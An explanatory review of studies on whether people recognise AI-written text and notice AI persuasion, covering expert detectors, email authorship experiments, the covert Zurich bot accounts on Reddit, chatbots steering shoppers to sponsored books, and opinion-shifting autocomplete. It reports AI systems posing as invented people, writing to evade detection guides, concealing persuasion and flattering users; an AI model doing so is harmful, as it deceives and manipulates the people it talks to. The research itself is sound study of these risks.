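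Russell and colleagues hired five freelancers to read 60 English non-fiction articles. Half came from publications such as the *New York Times* and *National Geographic*, and GPT-4o wrote the other half to the same headlines. Four of the freelancers either did not use LLMs or used them only for tasks other than writing. These four labelled 57% of the AI articles as AI-written, but also about 52% of the human ones, so they could barely tell the two apart. The fifth, who edited LLM text every day, was almost perfect. The researchers then recruited four more people with similar backgrounds, who all did about as well. On average, these five experts correctly flagged 93% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged between 3% and 4% of the human ones. Their d′ was above 3, compared with about 0.5 for the university lecturers who judged thesis excerpts.

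The four non-experts rated their confidence at 4.03 out of 5 on average, and the five experts at 4.39. The experts were much more skilled but only slightly more confident, so confidence was a poor guide to whose judgment to trust.

The experts then judged another 240 articles, including some from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-Pro. Across all 300, their majority vote was wrong once. Nobody told them during the study which verdicts were right, so they had probably learned from their work. Someone who edits ChatGPT's drafts all day sees thousands of examples knowing that ChatGPT wrote them, while someone who merely scrolls past AI writing isn't told what it is. That could also explain why the Czech question about frequency of use predicted nothing, since it covered people who ask LLMs for recipes or computer code.

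Nine people are a small sample, and the experts do not represent chatbot users in general. They show that the skill exists, but not how common it is.

### Why the experts' skill may not carry over to chats

Experience with chatbots gave no consistent advantage in Jones and Bergen's live chats. That doesn't contradict the result with articles, because the two tasks differ in several ways.

The articles were much longer than chat messages, so they gave a judge more evidence. If a model uses a telltale phrase at random places, once every 200 words on average, an 800-word article has about a 98% chance of containing it, but a 100-word passage has only about a 39% chance. The experts also spent longer on each text than Jakesch's participants, who typically spent 14 seconds on a profile. The experts earned $2 per article, or $15 to $30 an hour, so they spent roughly four to eight minutes reading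 each one and writing a paragraph to explain their verdict.

The genre also made the AI text easier to spot. Unlike small talk about someone's day, a magazine article has quotations, named experts and a conclusion, and the models tended to write each of these the same way. The expert readers noticed that every person quoted spoke in the same polished voice and that the endings were vaguely optimistic.

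Russell and colleagues also tested a disguise comparable to the persona prompts in the chats. They paid the experts $45 each to list the clues they used, turned the lists into a guidebook, and instructed o1-Pro to write articles that would fool a reader who followed the guidebook. Four of the five experts still caught between 87% and 100% of these articles, although one of them also wrongly accused 23% of the human authors of using AI. So disguise alone probably does not explain why people failed in the chats. A disguise may be much easier to keep up for eight short messages than for a whole article.

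Finally, the near-perfect result came from a majority vote. If five judges each catch 93% of AI-made articles and make their mistakes independently, a majority of them will catch 99.7%. If each judge were right only 55% of the time, the same vote would be right 59% of the time. The accuracy of a vote therefore depends on the skill the judges already have, and a person alone in a chat can't use one.

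### Two hundred messages

Milička and colleagues compare detecting AI with swimming. People who have never learned to swim usually know that they can't, because they have had to try or have seen how hard it is. But hardly anyone has been properly tested on recognising AI writing.

Suppose a woman receives 200 AI-made messages over a year. She recognises 40 of them and takes the other 160 for human. When she suspects a message, she looks more closely and finds confirmation, such as an account that posts every two minutes or that the platform soon removes. Nothing prompts her to check the other 160. As far as she knows, she received only 40 AI-made messages and recognised them all, so she concludes that her skill is nearly perfect when she has actually recognised 20% of them.

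She has calculated her success rate sensibly from the cases she knows about, but those cases are not a fair sample, because she only learns the truth about messages she already suspected. If she could find out who wrote 20 of the 200 messages, chosen at random, she would probably find about four catches and 16 misses. The Czech participants who received feedback had this advantage, because they learned the answer whatever they had guessed.

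The missing cases also distort her idea of what AI writing looks like. The 40 messages she caught were probably the clumsy ones, so she concludes that machines are stiff and repetitive. She takes the other 160 as examples of how people write. If many of them were warm and chatty, they strengthen her belief that warm and chatty messages come from people, and every miss makes the next one a little more likely. More such experience could make her worse at spotting AI messages. *Duped by Bots* (Kenny et al., 2022) found some sign of this before ChatGPT existed, when people with more experience of social media appeared to be worse at spotting fake personas.

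Her false alarms may also stay hidden. If she wrongly decides that a neighbour's email came from a chatbot, she may never mention it. If she does, the neighbour will deny using one, but so would someone who had. Teachers face the same problem when they accuse a student. Milička and colleagues cite an earlier study in which both novice and experienced teachers were rather overconfident about telling AI-made essays from those by learners of English. The experienced teachers did slightly better with good essays but failed with weak ones, perhaps because they did not realise that an AI can write badly on purpose.

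Even a public dispute may not settle whether AI wrote a text. Digital Trends' *Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher* reports that readers online accused three of the five winning entries in the 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize of being AI-made. A detection tool also flagged them as AI-made, but a separate check by the prize's publisher was inconclusive, so readers on either side could go on thinking they were right.

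People eventually discover some of the deceptions they missed. Someone who sends money to an invented fiancé will usually find out, and the loss is harsh feedback. But a reader whose opinion of a tax has shifted after a few friendly exchanges with a machine suffers no such loss, so they have no reason to go back and ask who was writing.

### Signs go out of date

People who have learned reliable signs can lose their advantage when a new model arrives. One of Russell's five experts caught between 87% and 100% of the AI-made articles in each of the first three rounds. This expert treated contractions, slang and words like "just" and "actually" as signs of a human writer. o1-Pro, which came out in the middle of the study, used such language freely. The expert's hit rate fell to 17% on its articles, and to zero on those it had written to evade the guidebook. The other four experts used different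 clues, and their hit rates hardly fell. Nobody gave this expert feedback, so nothing warned them that their signs had stopped working.

Some signs are so specific that they can disappear from one model to the next. The name Emily or Sarah appeared in 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude's, which would have been an excellent clue, but only one expert noticed the names. o1-Pro tended to use the names of real people instead.

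A sign can even come to mean the opposite. Russell's experts associated dashes with human writers and thought that AI text avoided them. By 2026, Weisberg was naming frequent dashes, along with the construction "not only X but also Y", among the habits that helped experienced users recognise AI-made stories. The two observations are hard to compare exactly, because she was commenting to the press rather than reporting a count, and was describing stories rather than articles. But a reader who applied the older rule to those stories would have taken the dashes as evidence of a human author.

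Users can also remove signs by editing, though a light edit may not be enough. In one round, Russell and colleagues put GPT-4o's articles through an extra paraphrasing step. The experts still recognized them as AI-written, and mentioned typical AI vocabulary in 88% of their correct explanations, compared with 70% for the unparaphrased articles. The paraphrasing seems to have added as many signs as it removed. A person who rewrites a draft by hand and knows which words to avoid would probably do better.

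Signs also stop working if people start to write more like machines. Someone who reads and edits chatbot prose every day could easily pick up the words common in it and use them in their own emails and conversations. A judge who relies on those words can then mistake human writing for a machine's. When the experts wrongly accused a human author, 31% of their explanations mentioned vocabulary, typically because the article contained words such as "delve" or "crucial".

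Suppose that one text in ten is AI-made, and that such a word appears in 60% of AI-made texts and 10% of human-made ones. A reader who relies on this sign will flag six AI-made texts and nine human-made ones in every 100 she reads, so 40% of her flags will be correct. If people adopt the word until it appears in 30% of their texts, she will flag the same six AI-made texts but 27 human-made ones, and only 18% of her flags will be correct.

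## Why people mostly do not suspect a machine

In most detection experiments, researchers tell participants that they may be dealing with a machine. People opening an ordinary email get no such warning. They may be good at recognising AI writing, but they won't use that skill unless something makes them wonder who wrote the message.

### From honest speakers to human authors

Timothy Levine, a communication researcher, has made a similar argument about lies. According to his 2014 truth-default theory, people assume that what others tell them is honest unless something prompts doubt. The prompt may be an obvious motive to lie, a shifty manner, a story that contradicts itself or the known facts, or a warning from someone else. Small oddities are often not enough. Even a listener who becomes suspicious may weigh the evidence and go back to believing the speaker. Levine thinks this default serves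 people well, because most of what they hear is honest and they could hardly hold a conversation while checking every sentence. But it also means that a liar who avoids the usual prompts will often succeed.

Levine developed truth-default theory to explain how people respond to human liars. The idea that people also assume a human author until something prompts doubt extends that theory, and one assumption can be true when the other is false. A clinic's automated reminder may be honest, and a friend who has a chatbot write a thank-you note has not necessarily lied. Different things also prompt people to doubt each assumption. A motive to deceive is a reason to doubt a claim, but it is hardly evidence that a machine wrote it.

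Research on attention leads to the same prediction. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (Zhu and Molnar, 2025) describes an experiment from May 2021 in which people judged someone who dined indoors or visited a crowded bar during the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants judged this riskier if they knew the person was unvaccinated. Those who heard nothing about vaccination did not think of it unprompted. They were as lenient as if the person had been vaccinated, and became more critical only when the researchers prompted them to consider it.

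### Judging Alex by an email

Zhu and Molnar tested whether people overlook AI in the same way. In November 2024, they asked 647 American adults to imagine receiving an email from someone called Alex. The email was a thank-you message from a close friend, a nanny's application, a cover letter for a data analyst's job or a colleague's feedback on a project. ChatGPT had written all four, at about 230 words each, but the instructions did not mention AI.

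After reading the email, one group was told that Alex had written all of it, a second that a chatbot had, and a third that it could be either. The rest were told nothing about authorship, as in ordinary life. Everyone then rated Alex on ten traits, including sincerity, intelligence and diligence. The table shows the combined ratings on a scale where zero is the average for all participants.

| What participants heard | Average impression of Alex |
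|---|---|
| Nothing about authorship | 0.43 |
| Alex wrote it | 0.39 |
| It could be either | 0.13 |
| A chatbot wrote it | −0.94 |

Disclosing AI use lowered Alex's rating by 1.69 standard deviations compared with human authorship, a very large difference for a psychology experiment. But people who heard nothing about authorship rated Alex about as favourably as people who believed Alex had written the email. The difference between those two groups, 0.07 standard deviations, was well within the range expected by chance.

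Zhu and Molnar also estimated how strongly the group that heard "it could be either" suspected AI. They assumed that an uncertain reader's impression is a weighted average of the two certain ones, so that the weight shows how likely the reader thinks AI is:

implied suspicion = (0.39 − 0.13) / (0.39 + 0.94) ≈ 19%

The same formula gives an estimate of zero suspicion in the group that was told nothing, with a margin of error that allows at most about 6%. Nobody asked these participants whether they suspected AI, so this is an inference from their ratings. The inference is fairly strong, because the harsh ratings after disclosure make it unlikely that they suspected AI but didn't mind.

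Zhu and Molnar consider even the 19% too low, because 46% of participants had used a chatbot to write or edit a message to someone in the previous two weeks. That comparison is doubtful, since a person who uses a chatbot for one message in two weeks writes many others without it. On average, participants had sent such messages on 2.25 of the 14 days, or 16%, and they presumably wrote other messages unaided on those days. For emails in general, 19% may have been about right or even too high, although AI probably writes a larger share of cover letters than of notes to friends. The near-zero suspicion among people who heard nothing is harder to justify.

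Dolan (2026), in *People remain "blissfully ignorant" of AI use in everyday messages*, describes a second experiment seven months later with another 654 Americans. The messages included a social media post about an internship, texts apologising for a cancelled dinner and a dating profile. The result was the same. People who heard nothing about authorship assumed the sender had put in as much mental effort as a confirmed human writer. People who knew a chatbot had written the text thought it took less effort and reflected the sender's feelings less accurately, and these judgements accounted for the whole penalty.

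Frequent users of AI were no more suspicious than other people, though Molnar had expected them to be. University of Michigan's *Most people do not realize when a personal message they receive* reports that people who used generative AI at least every other day penalised disclosed use slightly less than others did. When they heard nothing about authorship, they assumed a human writer as readily as others did. Someone who drafts her own emails with ChatGPT knows that others can do the same, but may not think of it when a friend's email arrives. Participants in the first experiment guessed that 34% of the people close to them had ever used a chatbot for messages, compared with 42% of Americans in general. They may have preferred to think their friends' messages were genuine.

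The two experiments used imagined situations and messages that needed no reply. People might be more careful with a real job or real money at stake. The second experiment took place around mid-2025, and habits may have changed since.

### Why senders keep quiet

A sender can alert readers by disclosing AI use, but has good reason not to, because readers penalize it. The penalty also extends well beyond personal emails. University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* describes 16 experiments with 27,000 people, in which readers valued creative writing less if they believed AI had produced it. The researchers tried changing a story's perspective, making the AI seem more human and presenting the work as a collaboration, but none of these reliably reduced the penalty.

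*The disclosure dilemma* (2025), an experiment with 1,500 people, found that audiences did not suspect AI in professional-quality public health messages when nobody disclosed it. Disclosing AI use at the start made the messages less credible, and people retained 17% less of the information. Revealing it afterwards substantially damaged trust in the source. Hiding AI use is therefore risky for the sender, but it usually works if readers rarely suspect anything.

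Whether people know they are talking to a machine can matter in live chats too. According to Heidelberg University's *When Artificial Intelligence Creates Stronger Emotional Closeness than a Human*, people who answered personal questions in a chat felt about as close to a chatbot as to a person, as long as they did not know it was a chatbot. In emotionally engaging conversations, they felt closer to the chatbot than to the person.

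### What a warning can do

A warning may make a large difference. In a study by Kober and colleagues (2026), which Ramos reviewed, accuracy was 85% after a warning and 52% without one. The participants were 21 women, who had text conversations with either an AI or a human experimenter.

Both figures are rough because the sample was so small. If each woman counts as one observation, the margin of error runs from about 65% to 95% with the warning and from about 32% to 71% without it, so the benefit could be large or fairly modest. A warning also can't give judges skill they lack. Jones and Bergen's interrogators knew that one of their two partners was a machine, and GPT-4.5 still fooled most of them. A warning probably helps most when a machine is easy to recognise once someone looks.

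### The Reddit experiment

A far more realistic test took place on Reddit's r/changemyview, a forum with about 3.8 million members where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They can award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view. In April 2025, the forum's moderators revealed that researchers from the University of Zurich had been secretly posting AI-written comments there.

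The researchers said they had created 13 accounts, according to heise online's *Unwanted AI experiment on Reddit*. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments over several months, according to The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*. They claimed personal experience of the subjects they argued about. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that their personas included a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. A separate bot scanned users' profiles to help personalise the replies, according to Vice's *AI chatbots secretly ran a mind control experiment on Reddit*. The researchers said they wrote none of the comments themselves but checked each one for harmful content.

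In a draft paper, the researchers claimed that their comments persuaded people three to six times as often as human comments did, as measured by deltas. They also wrote that no user had raised a concern that AI might have written their comments.

Both claims need caution because the draft had not gone through peer review. A delta is a public gesture that doesn't show whether the new opinion lasted. The human comments came from whoever chose to reply, probably including people who made little effort, so the ratio doesn't compare AI with skilled persuaders who were trying hard.

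The forum forbids users to accuse one another of arguing in bad faith, so the lack of complaints is weaker evidence of trust than it seems. Users with doubts had a reason not to post them, but they could have told the moderators, who instead learned about the experiment from the researchers. The forum's ban on AI-generated comments may have strengthened users' assumption that everyone there was human.

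The university's ethics commission formally warned the principal investigator, but the university initially defended publication, telling the moderators that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, then called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" and said the company was considering legal action. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the university now said that the results would remain unpublished and that it was investigating how the researchers had conducted the study. Because the withdrawal came amid protest and a legal threat, it is not evidence that the figures were wrong, but it left the claims without journal review.

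The main ethical objection was that the users had not agreed to take part. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I’ve ever seen." The moderators objected in particular to the false identities. They also pointed out that OpenAI had used a downloaded copy of the forum's posts to test how persuasive its models were, without experimenting on users who had not consented.

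The researchers replied that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible, and that the study's importance to society justified breaking the forum's rules. They were right that researchers cannot study unsuspecting people if they tell them about the study first. But they could have approached the moderators, who told Retraction Watch that they were happy to help researchers who contacted them first. They could also have recruited people who agreed to take part in a study without knowing its exact purpose, as Zhu and Molnar did, though this makes a study somewhat less realistic.

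Sara Gilbert, research director of Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, worried about the forum itself. She asked whether people would still trust that they were not talking to bots, and whether the community could serve its purpose if they didn't.

### What constant suspicion costs

Suspecting everyone would protect people from hidden bots, but it would also stop honest people with good arguments from persuading them. One reader commented under the Retraction Watch article that they would become unpersuadable if such AI became prevalent.

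Suspicion also leads to false accusations, which can outnumber correct ones when AI messages are uncommon. Suppose 100 of 1,000 messages are AI-made. The even-handed judge, with a 60% hit rate and a 40% false-alarm rate, makes 420 accusations, of which only 60, or about 14%, are correct. A much better judge, almost as good as the experts who edited AI text for a living, has a 90% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate. This judge makes 90 correct accusations and 45 false ones, so a third of the people accused are innocent.

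With H and F as before, and b for the base rate:

share of accusations that are right = bH / (bH + (1 − b)F)

The table applies this formula to the two invented judges and to the university lecturers in Ramos's review who judged thesis excerpts.

| Judge | 1% AI-made | 10% AI-made | 50% AI-made |
|---|---|---|---|
| H = 60%, F = 40% | 1.5% right | 14% right | 60% right |
| Lecturers (H = 57%, F = 36%) | 1.6% right | 15% right | 61% right |
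| H = 90%, F = 5% | 15% right | 67% right | 95% right |

When AI-made messages are rare enough, most accusations are wrong because there are so many more innocent people to accuse. Avoiding false alarms then matters more than catching every machine. If 10% of messages are AI-made, and a judge catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of human messages, 67% of the judge's accusations are correct. Catching every AI-made message would raise that share only to 69%, while halving the false-alarm rate would raise it to 80%.

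Universities already have to deal with accusations of AI use. Molnar told Dolan that vigilance among instructors can slide into paranoia, and mentioned a growing number of high-profile lawsuits over students whom colleges had failed or expelled for suspected AI use. The lawsuits show how much an accusation can harm both sides, though not how often accusations are false.

### Suspicion in book reviews

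In one study of Amazon book reviews, few readers said they suspected AI authorship, even when they were dissatisfied with the book. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, collected 863 reviews with one to three stars, covering 78 bestsellers, and had an LLM score how strongly each reviewer suspected AI authorship. Only 38 reviews (4.4%) scored high enough to count as suspicion, and two of these contained no such claim. No researcher had prompted the reviewers, and some may have had doubts that they did not write down.

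Books about generative AI were an exception. Reviewers alleged AI authorship in 13 of 37 critical reviews, or 35%, and all 13 concerned the same three titles. No other category exceeded 6%. A book about ChatGPT may make readers think of AI writing, but such books may also contain more of it. Dibia could not establish how much AI writing each category contained.

Seven of the 36 real accusations offered no evidence. Another seven mainly cited something concrete, such as AI-made images or an author who did not seem to exist. Most of the others cited style, shallow content or poor writing. Two reviewers accused books published in 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed, so these accusations were false. Nobody knows how many of the other 34 were right. Dibia thinks some reviewers use "AI-generated" as a complaint about formulaic writing.

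Sometimes several reviewers accused the same book of being AI-made. Their agreement is stronger evidence if they independently noticed different things, but Amazon shows customers earlier reviews, so one accusation may have prompted the next. The suspicious reviewers complained more about shallow content and poor presentation than other critics did. If disappointment is what makes readers suspect AI, they will rarely suspect an AI-made book that they enjoy.

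### When trust is reasonable

On the 1,000 messages, someone who never suspects anyone makes 100 mistakes, while the judge with the 60% hit rate makes 400. If misses and false accusations are equally bad, this judge would do better to trust everyone when fewer than 40% of messages are AI-made. For the judge with the 90% hit rate, that threshold is only about 5%. Above these thresholds, more than half of each judge's accusations would be right.

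But wrongly suspecting AI and failing to suspect it are seldom equally bad mistakes. Zhu and Molnar suggest that people may give senders the benefit of the doubt because they consider a false accusation worse than naivety. If so, the participants who were told that the email could have been written by a person or by AI may have suspected AI more than their ratings implied. This leniency seems sensible with a thank-you note, since a reader loses little if a chatbot helped write it, while accusing a friend of using one could damage the friendship.

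A request for money from an online friend is different, because a missed fraud may cost a person their savings, while checking may take only a phone call. If a missed fraud would be 99 times as bad as a needless check, checking is worthwhile whenever the chance of fraud exceeds 1%. The base-rate problem matters much less here, because a person can make the call without accusing anyone.

Users of r/changemyview could examine a general argument about policing without knowing or trusting its author. But the Zurich accounts also offered personal experience as evidence, and a rape victim's testimony is weak evidence if the victim does not exist. Users had no easy way to check these stories, and challenging one would have been cruel if the victim were real.

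Levine defends trust on the grounds that most messages are honest. Assuming that a message has a human author is reasonable on similar grounds, as long as people write most messages. Until a few years ago, that assumption was almost always right. It will be wrong more often as the share of AI-made messages grows, but people may be slow to notice, because they seldom find out which messages they misjudged. Zhu and Molnar found no sign that suspicion had grown between their experiments, which were seven months apart.

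## Noticing that one is being steered

Someone who opens ChatGPT or a shop's chat window knows that a machine is answering, but she still has to judge whether it is pushing her towards something. She may miss the push, or notice it and go along anyway.

### What recognition is supposed to do

In 1994, the marketing researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed the persuasion knowledge model, the best-known account of how people deal with persuasion. According to the model, people gradually learn what persuaders want, which tactics they use and how to respond. Suppose a shop assistant tells a customer that a coat suits her. The customer takes this as a friendly opinion until she finds out that the assistant earns a commission. She then recognises the compliment as a sales tactic and gives it less weight, a shift that Friestad and Wright called a change of meaning.

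People often resist once they recognise an attempt to persuade them, but the model doesn't imply that they always do. The customer may decide that the coat suits her regardless of the commission, or she may be too busy to think about the assistant's motives. In experiments published in 2000, Margaret Campbell and Amna Kirmani found that customers absorbed in a transaction with a flattering shop assistant were less likely to suspect an ulterior motive than people who simply watched.

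People may not notice the influence afterwards either, because they can come to believe they always held their new opinion, and then they have no reason to ask who changed their mind. In a 1973 study, George Goethals and Richard Reckman asked American high school students for their opinions on many social issues, including bussing children to integrate schools. Some days later, students who agreed with one another about bussing discussed it in small groups. Each group also included a student whom the researchers had given arguments for the other side, and many participants changed their minds. The researchers then asked them to recall their original answers, and told them that these were on file. A comparison group remembered its answers well, but the students whose views had shifted recalled opinions close to their new ones.

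### Choosing a book with a chatbot's help

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested whether shoppers notice when a chatbot steers them. In January and February 2026, 2,012 American e-book readers each chose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. Software randomly selected one in five of the displayed books to count as sponsored. The sponsored books were therefore no better on average than the others, and people choosing at random would have picked one about 20% of the time.

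One group used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. The other four groups talked to a chatbot that searched the catalogue and recommended books. For the first, the chatbot put sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. For the second, the researchers instructed it to persuade people to choose a sponsored book. The third group got the same persuasive chatbot, but with a warning that it would promote some books and a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book. For the fourth, the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people without letting them notice. The researchers randomly assigned each chat participant one of five models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek's v3.2 or Alibaba's Qwen3 235b.

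| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Reported bias | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Chat with active persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Active persuasion, labels and warning | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
| Active persuasion, concealed | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

Moving from a search page to a chat made little difference by itself, and the gap between the first two rows could be due to chance. Telling the models to persuade made a large difference, and the five models did not differ significantly in how well they did so.

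The models seldom told outright lies about the books. They praised the sponsored ones, linked them to the reader's tastes and wrote an average of 67 more words about each. They also raised doubts about the other books or described them too flatly to interest anyone. People were most likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations where the model criticized or neglected the alternatives. The models chose their own tactics, so this doesn't prove that neglect worked better than praise. Because the models seldom lied, checking the facts would probably have helped shoppers very little. They would have had to compare the descriptions and ask why some books got so much more space than others.

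### How the detection score works

After choosing, participants said whether they had noticed any bias or promotional steering. Those who said yes named the books they thought the system had favoured. Their score was the share of those books that were sponsored, so someone who named two books and was right about one scored 50%. Those who reported no bias scored zero. The figures in the table are averages over everyone in a group.

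Most of the active-persuasion group failed because they never became suspicious. Only 22.3% reported bias, but 80.1% of the books those people named were sponsored, and multiplying the two gives the group's score of 17.9%. The same score could also arise if everyone suspected something but mostly named the wrong books. The signs were clear enough for those who became suspicious, though these people may also have been more observant than the rest.

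Someone who saw four sponsored books and named only one of them would still score 100%, so the score is not a hit rate. There is also no false-alarm rate, because every group shopped with some form of promotion. The people who reported bias on the search page named sponsored books only 24.4% of the time, which is close to guessing, so some of them were probably suspicious by nature.

A participant who chose a sponsored book, noticed nothing and says "it didn't influence me" may well be right, because some people chose a sponsored book without being persuaded. With neutral descriptions, about 27 people in 100 did so. Active persuasion raised this to 61, so it changed the choice of roughly 34 people in 100. Nobody, including the participants, can tell which 34, because that would require knowing what each person would have chosen from a neutral chatbot.

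Of the participants who had read a warning and seen the labels, 60% still reported no bias. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people noticed the labels but did not connect them with the chatbot's advice. Some may also have felt that openly labelled advertising isn't bias. Either way, 35.1% probably understates how many people knew which books were sponsored. But if they did know, it didn't protect them much, because more than half still chose a sponsored book.

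The labels and warning may have helped a little. The share of people choosing a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower with them than without, but the margin of error runs from a 12.6-point drop to a 1.2-point rise. The comparison is also slightly weakened because the researchers tested the labels in February and unlabelled active persuasion in January.

### Hiding the persuasion also weakened it

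When the researchers told the chatbot to conceal its aim, the detection score fell from 17.9% to 9.5%, but the share of people choosing a sponsored book also fell, from 61.2% to 40.7%. The chatbot had cut back on the tactics that seemed to work, tying sponsored books to the reader's tastes less often and describing the other books almost as fully as the sponsored ones. Differences in tactics and wording accounted statistically for over 90% of the drop in persuasion.

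Compared with the neutral chatbot, open persuasion led about 34 more people in every 100 to choose a sponsored book, and about 12 more to report bias. With concealed persuasion, the increases were about 14 and 4. The effect on choices was therefore about three-fifths smaller, and the effect on reported bias about two-thirds smaller. Concealed persuasion may have been harder to notice mainly because it was weaker.

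This is mildly reassuring because it suggests that strong steering tends to leave signs. But the experiment tried only one instruction to conceal, and a company could try hundreds and keep whichever sold the most books with the fewest complaints. Even the result here might satisfy a seller, since concealed persuasion still raised sponsored choices well above the neutral chatbot's level, while the share of people reporting bias was not clearly higher.

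### Did people regret their choice?

Before learning about the sponsorship, participants could keep their book or take a dollar. In the active-persuasion group, 37.6% kept the book, compared with 33.1% in the search group. The differences across the five groups could be due to chance. The researchers then revealed the purpose of the experiment and which books were sponsored, and let everyone choose again. The share keeping the book fell to 32.4% in the active-persuasion group and 31.8% in the search group.

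Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models created genuine conviction, because most people who had kept their book still wanted it after learning how the chatbot had promoted it, but that may be too generous. The catalogue's average price was $7.40, yet most people in every group preferred a dollar to their book, so few can have been strongly attached to it. Readers had voted these titles among the best of the 2010s and 2020s, so a steered shopper would probably still get a decent book. Choosing between that book and a dollar doesn't show whether she would have liked another book more.

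After the debriefing, 26 of the 404 participants who had faced active persuasion gave up their book for the dollar, about one in six of those who had kept it, while five switched the other way. The drop was just as large among people who had seen the labels throughout. They already knew which books were sponsored, so they must have learned something else from the debriefing, perhaps how hard the chatbot had pushed them to change their minds.

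These were small purchases in a single session, and the researchers asked participants not to look up the books elsewhere. Someone buying insurance would have more reason to be careful and could check a second source.

### Assistants that finish the sentence

A shopper can at least ask whose interests a recommendation serves. That question is harder to ask about a program that suggests the next few words of an email, because the program doesn't appear to recommend anything.

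In an early study, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with a GPT-3 assistant that the researchers had set up to argue for one side. They were twice as likely as people writing alone to produce a paragraph agreeing with the assistant, according to Waldron (2023) in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*. A survey afterwards found that their own opinions had also moved towards the assistant's view.

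Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues have since tested the effect more thoroughly, in two experiments with 2,582 people. Dolan (2026) describes the design in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. One group wrote alone. Another saw suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, all favouring the tests, and could accept each one by pressing tab. A third read a list of the same arguments before writing without help.

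On a five-point scale, people who wrote with the suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's position than those who wrote alone. The list of arguments had a weaker effect, so the arguments themselves don't fully explain the shift. The roughly 30% who accepted no suggestions were also closer to the assistant's position. They were not a random sample, since they chose to reject the suggestions. But people who reject every argument for testing should, if anything, be more opposed to it than average, so this selection is unlikely to explain the result.

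In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before writing about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant now used GPT-4 and leaned left or right depending on the topic. People who wrote with the assistant moved from their earlier opinions towards its side, while those who wrote without it did not.

Few people noticed that the assistant was steering them. Science News Explores' *Sneaky* reports that three-quarters of the people who received suggestions found them "reasonable and balanced", and Dolan reports that most completely disagreed that the assistant had influenced them. This may partly have been a fair judgement of each suggestion, because a single sentence in favour of testing can be reasonable, and the slant only becomes obvious when every suggestion favours the same side. People also judged the assistant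 after their own views had moved towards its position, which would have made its suggestions look more balanced. A shift of half a point may also be too small to notice.

In the second experiment, the researchers told some people beforehand that the assistant was biased and others immediately afterwards, but neither warning reduced the shift. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* quotes Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, as saying that "nothing helped". With 1,097 people divided among several groups, the experiment could have missed a small benefit, but a large one is unlikely.

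The reason may be that people had partly persuaded themselves. Older research suggests that someone who writes in favour of a position may adjust her opinion to fit what she has written, or infer her opinion from it. In 1970, Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell had students write essays against their own views, and found that those whose views shifted misremembered what they had thought before. If the assistant works this way, a user told to distrust it may still trust the sentences she wrote herself. But Williams-Ceci points out that the experiments with the assistant were not designed to identify the mechanism, and they measured opinions only in the short term.

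Users may be even less suspicious of a model that agrees with them, since it gives them no disagreement to notice. The Transmitter describes experiments in which people trusted flattering models more and often called them "objective", "fair" or "honest", even when the models only repeated the users' own views.

### Does it help to know the source?

There is only weak evidence that knowing a machine wrote a message makes people more careful with it, even if they can't notice the steering itself.

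Salvi and colleagues studied recognition and persuasion together in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025). They had 900 people debate briefly online against either a person or GPT-4, which is now an old model. Some opponents also received basic information about the participant, such as age and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that participants would agree more with their opponent afterwards were 81% higher than in debates with a human who lacked it. Yet participants facing GPT-4 recognised it as a machine about three times in four. Those facing a human did no better than chance, so d′, a measure of how well participants told the two apart, was lower than that figure suggests. Still, most of those who faced GPT-4 recognised it, and as a group they were easy to persuade.

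People who thought their opponent was an AI moved further towards its position than people who thought they were debating a human. This doesn't show that the belief made them more receptive, since people who had just lost an argument may have found it more comfortable to say that their opponent was an AI.

A label avoids this problem, because researchers can decide at random who sees it. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) had 1,601 Americans read a message by GPT-4o supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. One group read that an expert AI model had written the message, another that a human policy expert had, and a third read nothing about authorship. The researchers ran the experiment in July 2024 and published it in *PNAS Nexus* in 2026.

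The study measured each person's support before and after reading, with no control group that read nothing. Support rose by an average of 9.74 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Almost everyone who saw the AI label believed it, but it made no measurable difference. Support rose 0.11 points more with the AI label than with no label, with a margin of error from 1.73 points less to 1.96 points more. Even at the low end of that range, the label would have removed only a little under a fifth of the shift. Support rose 1.04 points less with the AI label than with the human label, which could also be due to chance. Older people were an exception, as their support rose about 3 points less with the AI label than with the human one.

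The experiment may understate the effect labels can have in some settings. "Expert AI model" is a flattering description, and the messages relied on evidence, which readers may accept from any source. The researchers also chose topics on which few people hold firm views. When asked, 31% of those who saw no label thought an AI had written the message, so a label would have given them no new information.

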